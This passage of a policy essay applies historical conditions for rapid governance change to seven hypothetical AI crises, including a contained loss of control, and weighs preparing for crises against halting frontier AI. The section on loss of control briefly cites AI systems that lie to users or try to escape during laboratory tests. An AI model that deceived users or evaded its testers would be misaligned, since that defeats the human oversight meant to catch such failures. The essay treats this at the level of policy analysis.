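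Other studies of spending also give the ratchet limited support. *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe 1993) examined American figures since 1800 and clearly identified ratchets only for the First World War and the Great Depression. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson 2010) used nearly two centuries of data from Sweden and Britain. It found some sign of a ratchet in Britain after 1948, but concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of rising spending. The ratchet therefore better explains why emergency rules survive than why governments spend more.

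Both theories can hold in the same case, because one concerns who benefits and the other what governments are allowed to do. After 2008, American officials kept new powers over banks while the four largest banks kept their position. Japan kept its stricter nuclear regulator while its government returned to supporting nuclear power.

### Limits of the comparison

These episodes are not a random sample, because historians study cases where something dramatic happened or conspicuously failed to happen. The table includes failures, but nobody has a list of the shocks after which no one proposed a reform. With such a list, we might find that refusing to change is often damaging, or that a plan is often ready, and that no change follows.

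Sixteen cases is also a small sample. Six of the eight lasting changes met all five conditions at least partly, so it is impossible to tell from those six which conditions were necessary. Only the Atomic Energy Act and Russia's reforms lasted with a condition missing.

The evidence that powerful beneficiaries help rapid changes last is weaker than it looks. Two of the ten rapid changes lacked such beneficiaries, and those same two failed to last. If beneficiaries made no difference, the chance of this overlap would be 1 in 45. But if the Atomic Energy Act were also classified as lacking powerful beneficiaries, three changes would lack them, and the chance that both failures would be among those three would rise to 1 in 15. Even these odds overstate the evidence, because beneficiaries stood out only after a search through five conditions.

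Hindsight affects the entries, because it is easy to call a reform's beneficiaries powerful once the reform has survived. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (García-Montoya and Mahoney) offers a more disciplined approach. We can judge whether a cause was necessary by imagining history without it and asking how much else would have to change for the outcome to happen anyway. We can judge whether it was sufficient by keeping it and asking how small a change would prevent the outcome. India's two governments of 1991 are close to a real instance of the second test, and they suggest that the currency crisis was not sufficient.

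The cases are not fully independent either. China's reformers of 1898 copied Japan, Russia's plan resembled Poland's, and Indian officials watched China. If one success encourages another, the eight lasting changes are weaker evidence than eight independent cases would be.

The table may also omit the role of ideas. Capano and colleagues found that ideas played a part in about 70% of the cases they reviewed, most often through framing, or how people describe a crisis and its cause. Framing might explain why some leaders thought refusal would be damaging and others in a similar position did not.

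Ten years may be too short as well. In a book on critical junctures edited by Collier and Munck, Timothy Scully warns that researchers who don't let enough time pass risk finding "false positives". Belgium's 2003 law to close its nuclear reactors would have passed a ten-year test, but Belgium repealed it in 2025.

### Confidence in each condition

| Condition | What it helps to explain | Confidence | Finding that would overturn it |
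|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal is costly to those in power** | Fast adoption | Fairly high | Many rapid changes that leaders could have refused at little cost |
| **A plan is ready** | Fast adoption | Moderate | Records showing that plans were just as common before shocks that changed nothing |
| **Veto players are weakened** | Fast adoption | Moderate | A large sample in which permanent changes, like Covid measures, came equally fast whoever could block them |
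| **State capacity** | How fully a change takes effect | Low | Weak and strong governments carrying out similar reforms equally well |
| **New beneficiaries can defend the change** | Survival | Moderate | Many changes that lasted without organised support, or that governments repealed despite it |
| **The size of the shock predicts poorly** | Why similar shocks end differently | Moderate | A measure of size, fixed in advance, that predicts lasting change better than the conditions above |

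Having something to lose by refusing ranks highest among the conditions because it was present in every rapid change and distinguishes the Baruch Plan from the treaties after Chernobyl. It is also the easiest condition to misjudge at the time. Stalin's reasons for refusing the Baruch Plan are much clearer from his papers than they were to diplomats in 1946.

The two AI entries are a fairer test than the other sixteen because their outcomes are still unknown, so nobody can adjust the entries to fit them. If a strict federal law passes by July 2029 even though the president could have refused it with few consequences, that would count against the condition ranked highest here.

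## AI disruptions that could restructure governance quickly

Analysts have tried to predict which AI crises would lead to new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues list four factors, based on the 2008 financial crisis, a worldwide cyberattack in 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic. People must see the event as a shared crisis. Someone whose authority they accept must be able to act. The laws, forums or emergency procedures needed for that action must already exist. And enough of those involved must gain from the new rules to keep them going.

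Others have compared disasters that led to treaties with disasters that did not. They conclude that governments are more likely to sign a treaty if the harm crosses borders and has a clear cause, a trusted expert body exists, a solution is ready, and rivals' interests roughly align.

Some people want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, because they expect it to kill everyone. They set stricter criteria for a useful warning shot. It has to be reasonably likely and come while there is still time to respond. It should be sudden, vivid and surprising, so that people don't gradually get used to the danger. People have to blame AI for it, and a workable policy has to be available. It also has to turn people against building more powerful AI, although many disasters could make them want more powerful AI instead.

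Both these lists and the historical cases include a ready plan and leaders who have something to lose by refusing it. The last criterion for warning shots adds to the historical conditions, which help predict whether rules will change but not whether the new rules will restrict a technology or spread it.

Two of Wilkinson and colleagues' claims fit the history less well. They expect a crisis to weaken vetoes, but several of the veto players in the earlier cases had lost power before the decisive moment, and those who still had it, such as Stalin in 1946, could refuse. They also expect the most change from crises that hurt all the major powers equally and the least from those in which countries can blame one another. Chernobyl harmed Europe far more than the United States, and it was clear which government to blame, yet it led to two treaties in five months.

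### Seven scenarios

The table applies the historical conditions to seven possible shocks in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The entries are guesses, and other countries may respond differently. Nagar and Eaves expect national institutions to diverge more if AI advances quickly and only a few countries control it.

| Scenario | Refusal costly to leaders | Plan ready | Veto players weakened | State capacity | Beneficiaries able to defend the change | Rapid change | Would it last? | Confidence |
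|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadly accident plainly caused by AI** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Likely, within one industry | Probably | Moderate |
| **Cyberattack on essential services** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Likely, on security | Probably | Fairly high |
| **AI-assisted pandemic** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Emergency powers likely, AI rules uncertain | Mostly not | Moderate on emergency powers, low on AI rules |
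| **Contained loss of control** | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Likely in companies, uncertain in law | Uncertain | Low |
| **Mass job loss within two years** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Likely, as income support | Only if the job loss does | Moderate on payments, low on anything larger |
| **Rival's military breakthrough** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Likely, towards state control | As long as the rivalry | Moderate |
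| **Gradual displacement of human decision-makers** | No | No | No | No | No | Unlikely | Possibly, if change comes slowly | Low |

### Accidents and attacks

The Boeing 737 MAX is a fairly close precedent for a deadly accident caused by AI. Its software pushed the nose down when a sensor failed, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The plane kept flying after the first crash, but within three days of the second, China, Europe and the United States had grounded it. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft.

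Regulators could act that fast because they already had the power to ground planes. An AI accident would therefore probably bring quick change in aviation, cars or medical equipment, where regulators have similar powers. Victims' families, insurers and the regulators themselves would defend the new rules. But the rules might cover only the industry where people died, leaving the company that trained the model free to carry on as before.

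Investigators might also struggle to say what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. A regulator who cannot name a specific repair may have to choose between writing a vague rule and taking the whole system out of use.

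Cyberattacks have more often led to new rules, though narrow ones. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, but that little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for responding. In May 2021 a similar attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to shut down a main source of petrol for the southeastern United States. Three weeks later, federal officials required pipeline companies to report attacks. Reporting had previously been voluntary.

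After an AI-driven attack on power or water supplies, governments would probably extend existing security policies, with mandatory standards, faster incident reporting and more money for defence. Security companies would profit from these rules and defend them. Governments would be much less likely to restrict AI itself, since defenders want capable AI too. If the attacker were a foreign government, people would direct most of their anger at that government.

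Covid shows that even a huge disaster can have little effect on the research suspected of causing it. Many experts thought a laboratory leak was possible, yet *Will there be warning shots?* points out that governments did not agree to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. An AI-assisted pandemic would be even harder to trace. The virus might carry no sign that its designer used AI, and the designer could have spread the work over several models or used one that runs on a private computer. Even if a developer's records revealed the cause, the company could argue that the right response was to build better AI for making vaccines.

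Governments would still take emergency powers within weeks, as they did in 2020, and drop most of them later. Tighter controls on ordering synthetic DNA seem more likely to last than a limit on AI models, because only a small industry would bear the cost of those controls.

The US government would probably find a loss of control the hardest of these events to deal with. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined which capabilities governments would need in 28 hypothetical crises. They judged that existing agencies could improvise part of the response to a biological attack or cyberattack, but much less of the response to AI that had escaped control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they rated 12 of 13 capabilities as indispensable, meaning that a government lacking any one of them would fail. The study was a small pilot that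 rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities the team had listed, with at most two people rating each.

If the developer contained the AI before anyone died, politicians would lose little by doing nothing. This fits the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which has so far changed company practice more than law. Three Mile Island is a more hopeful precedent, because it led to stricter rules within a year even though it harmed almost nobody. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every American reactor, and no agency has comparable powers over AI models. Repeated small incidents could also make the next one seem ordinary. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that this has already happened with AI systems that lie to their users or try to escape during laboratory tests.

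### Mass job loss

The American response to Covid is the best guide to how a government might handle sudden mass unemployment. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and signed the CARES Act two weeks later. The act lengthened unemployment benefits, as Congress had done in every recession since 1957, according to RAND's *A Bell That Can't Be Unrung* (2021). The new measures were higher payments and coverage for workers who had never qualified, such as the self-employed. JPMorganChase calls the wider coverage the largest expansion of eligibility in the history of federal unemployment insurance.

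In August 2021 the programme for these workers was still supporting 5.4 million people, and its recipients made up 44% of everyone claiming benefits in one week that month, according to the Joint Economic Committee (2021) of Congress. The programme ended in early September, after 21 states had already left it. The extra weeks of benefits for other workers ended at the same time. California Policy Lab's *Expiration of Pandemic Jobless Programs Caused Unprecedented Drop in Access* calls this a "benefits cliff".

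An expanded child tax credit followed a similar course. From July 2021 it paid parents up to $300 a month for each child, and according to the Economic Policy Institute, the number of children in poverty fell from 9.3 million in 2019 to 3.8 million in 2021. The payments stopped that December. In 2022 the number rose back to 9.0 million, which a Census Bureau official quoted in The Week's *How the end of expanded child tax credits led to a spike* called a return to the pre-pandemic level.

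The Economic Policy Institute's *The end of key U.S. public assistance measures pushed millions of people* attributes the rise to the loss of the credit and other relief. Supporters had hoped that so many families would value the payments that no politician would dare end them. According to the Roosevelt Institute, commentators later wondered why this support never appeared, but political barriers often stop a policy from building its own defenders. The payments also lasted only six months, which left little time for support to grow. Families spent the money on things like after-school care, as the Los Angeles Times (2023) recalled, and had no organisation through which to defend it. Senate support faded as the economy recovered, according to Medill on the Hill, and of the main measures only the larger health insurance subsidies were extended.

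If AI destroyed millions of jobs within two years, Congress would probably respond quickly again, because it has used most of these programmes before. The payments might last longer this time. Unemployment fell from nearly 15% in April 2020 to about 4% by the end of 2021, which removed the reason for emergency support. Jobs lost to AI might not come back, in which case the people who lost them would still need help at the next election.

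Payments might not satisfy displaced workers, however. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why welfare benefits have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties, and considers whether these workers also miss the status and purpose their jobs gave them. If so, mass job loss could bring down a government without producing a better welfare system. The new rulers might restrict AI, or weaken courts and regulators that had nothing to do with it.

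It is unclear whether these workers could still threaten people in power. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. *Embodied AI* (2025) warns that AI-controlled robots would make employers less dependent on human labour and less responsive to it, and could eventually do all physical work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies in effect that people would keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

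Workers who can vote have an advantage that the farm labourers of 1830 lacked. But a government also depends on people to carry out its orders. In Leipzig in 1989, the police did not shoot, and the protests grew. If machines replaced police officers and soldiers, a government would not have to persuade anyone to shoot, which would probably weaken the public more than losing the power to strike.

The threat-of-revolution model implies that workers who expect to lose their leverage should demand something permanent while they still have it, such as shares in AI companies or a constitutional right to an income. But such a promise would offer little protection if workers could no longer punish anyone for breaking it.

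### A rival's military breakthrough

A military breakthrough by China would give American leaders a strong reason to act. A few officials who had seen the intelligence could begin the response even if the public was not alarmed. They would have to choose between taking control of AI development and sharing control with China.

The best-known plan for a government takeover of advanced AI development comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, summarise his prediction that the government will bar private companies from the most advanced work and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. They are less certain than he is, and compare a government that waited that long to a student working all night before an exam.

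Full nationalisation seems less likely than a partial takeover in which AI companies keep their shareholders but officials control security, releases and military use. The government already has some of the necessary powers, as it showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The companies would also find it hard to refuse, because they need permits, chips and public contracts.

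Whether a government takeover of AI lasted would depend largely on the rivalry behind it. The United States took over its railways in December 1917, during the First World War, and returned them to their owners in 1920 under closer regulation. Government control of nuclear weapons outlasted the Second World War because the Soviet Union soon had its own. A contest over AI looks more like the nuclear case, and the armed forces and their contractors would defend continued government control.

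Shared control would be safer if it worked, since neither China nor the United States would have to race, but it would be much harder to achieve. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept outside access to the inner workings of its models, and that the United States sees no reason to bind companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. The Baruch Plan failed partly because it would have kept one country permanently behind the other, and a breakthrough would create the same problem.

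An agreement would be more likely if the other side caught up quickly, because both would then have something to lose. Even then, the first agreement would probably be modest, such as an emergency telephone line or a promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The most likely sequence is therefore state control first and limited cooperation years later. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer whom Winter and Bullock also discuss, wants to avoid centralised control by developing technologies that favour defence. That could reduce the danger over time, but it would be little help to a president who had just learned that the country was behind.

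### Displacement without an event

Human decision-makers could also lose control without any crisis. An agency might let AI rank applications, then recommend decisions, then make them, with officials signing whatever it produced. No single step would give opponents a reason to mobilise. Of the seven scenarios, this one is least likely to pass a three-year test, though it might change governance the most. Mahoney and Thelen would call it drift, because the laws would stay the same while their effect changed.

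*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that visible crises would further weaken human oversight of AI. Each emergency takes money and skilled staff away from long-term work, until the institution no longer has people able to question what its AI systems recommend. Meanwhile, the systems keep applying the values their designers gave them years earlier. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions.

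Those dates follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real governments. The mechanism is more plausible than the timetable. Sahoo proposes protecting budgets for preventive work and requiring people to deliberate over certain decisions themselves. Both measures would cost little to adopt now compared with rebuilding the expertise later, but a finance minister looking for savings would see them as waste.

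### Responses that do not fit the cause

A crisis can give power to a faction whose plan has little to do with the crisis. The United States invaded Iraq 18 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though Iraq's government had taken no part in them. George W. Bush had campaigned in 2000 for a "humble" foreign policy, and there was no great public demand for an invasion until his administration began to argue for one.

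But the plan was older than the attacks. The Project for the New American Century, a think tank, had called for Saddam Hussein's removal in January 1998, and that October Congress made supporting his removal official policy. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who had signed the think tank's letter, were running the Defense Department by 2001. The attacks made their view of the world seem more convincing, and fear of a worse attack with biological or nuclear weapons won the plan the remaining support it needed.

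*Will there be warning shots?* finds some hope in this precedent, because officials who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster to do it if they were in office. A company that wanted public money for defensive AI could also use the disaster to make its case, as could an official who wanted to monitor citizens more closely. The cause of the disaster would limit these arguments less than one might hope, and the result would depend on who was in office with a plan.

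Iraq is also a poor model for making a policy last. Investigators found no stockpiles of the weapons cited to justify the war, and the occupation authorities disbanded the Iraqi army, which left many armed men without work. Politicians who had supported the invasion lost votes over it in later elections. If leaders halted AI development after an accident that turned out to have an ordinary cause, they might lose support in the same way. Much of the evidence about Iraq was secret, so few people could check it before the invasion. Developers and intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about advanced AI, which creates a similar risk that they will exaggerate dangers and an equal risk that they will hide real ones.

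### When AI moves faster than the law

Nagar and Eaves cite METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in 20 months, the time between ChatGPT's release and the EU's AI Act coming into force, and about 35-fold in three years. Completing longer tasks doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, but a law based on what AI could do during a crisis might be written for a much weaker technology than the one that existed when the law took effect.

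Even a well-drafted definition can go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock describe a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, so it understates what DeepSeek spent, but the bill would still have missed an important model. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress uses the same $100 million threshold.

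Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions. This is faster than passing a new law, but it gives unelected officials more control over a very large industry. They suggest narrow powers and close supervision by Congress and the White House, though the field moves faster than congressional hearings.

If legislatures can't keep up with AI, presidents and ministers will make more of the decisions using powers they already have. This makes a rapid response more likely, but the response is less likely to last because the next president can undo it alone.

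### Concentrated power

Fast responses also tend to concentrate power. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that take effect automatically when an AI crisis meets conditions set in advance, subject to judicial oversight and strict transparency. Governments could then demand data or restrict a system within hours. Fixed conditions are safer than a leader's judgement, but somebody still has to decide whether an event has met them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that disputes over a threshold can block action altogether. With AI, settling such a dispute may depend on records that only the developer has.

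Expiry dates are another common safeguard, and they have a mixed record. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The pandemic payments also had expiry dates, and most ended on time. Security agencies could argue for keeping the surveillance powers, but families receiving the child tax credit had no comparable advocate. Expiry dates may therefore be more reliable for ending public benefits than state powers.

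A government that could switch off any company's AI would have great influence over rivals and critics who depended on that AI. Courts and legislatures could limit this influence by requiring a public explanation within days of each shutdown order and a quick appeal. Dividing the power between several bodies would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response when an AI system really had escaped.

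Power can also shift between countries. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries suffered from the 2008 crisis but had little say in the financial rules that followed. The same could happen with AI, since the United States and China have most of the computing power and leading companies.

### Preparing for a crisis or acting before one

The historical cases partly support preparation, since every rapid change among them had at least part of a plan ready. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now, with a fixed core and optional parts to suit the emergency. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigerators. American negotiators had a draft years before enough governments were willing to sign. Wilkinson and colleagues also want national AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, which would require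 far more money. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, while large cloud computing companies expected to invest about $527 billion in 2026.

Winter and Bullock argue that if there is a real chance AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost any public spending that could improve the outcome is worth it, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. For now, they would spend mainly on gathering information, protecting whistleblowers and testing models. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for certainty will act too late.

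Their argument is more convincing about money than about power. A capable agency can misuse what it knows, and under a hostile president it could do more damage than a weak one. But improvising is also risky. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its leading risk from 2008 to 2020, yet Mengesha and colleagues report that its plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. They favor preparing abilities that are useful in many different crises. Coordination did well under most of the decision rules they tried, so deciding now which agency would lead in each kind of emergency would be an inexpensive first step.

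Companies' own commitments cannot replace this work. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers set different danger thresholds, and that Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures. A company that stopped alone would lose customers while its rivals continued.

*Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any disaster that did serve as a warning would come from a weaker system, so companies could blame its lack of intelligence and promise that a smarter one would be safer. On this view, a treaty drafted in advance but held until a crisis would be useless against the worst outcome, and governments should halt frontier development now rather than wait for a crisis.

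Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether serious but survivable failures will come first. If they do, people who have prepared could use one to establish lasting rules; otherwise, only earlier action would help. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis "second-best" and recommend it because they think agreement beforehand is unachievable. Winter and Bullock also think a halt has no realistic chance soon, and they oppose one anyway, partly because research would continue in authoritarian countries.

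Governments have sometimes agreed on limits without a disaster prompting them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases on the continent, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. Under both, countries mostly gave up things they did not yet have. A halt to AI development would cost companies and their investors far more, because they have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars, and each new data centre adds to that cost.
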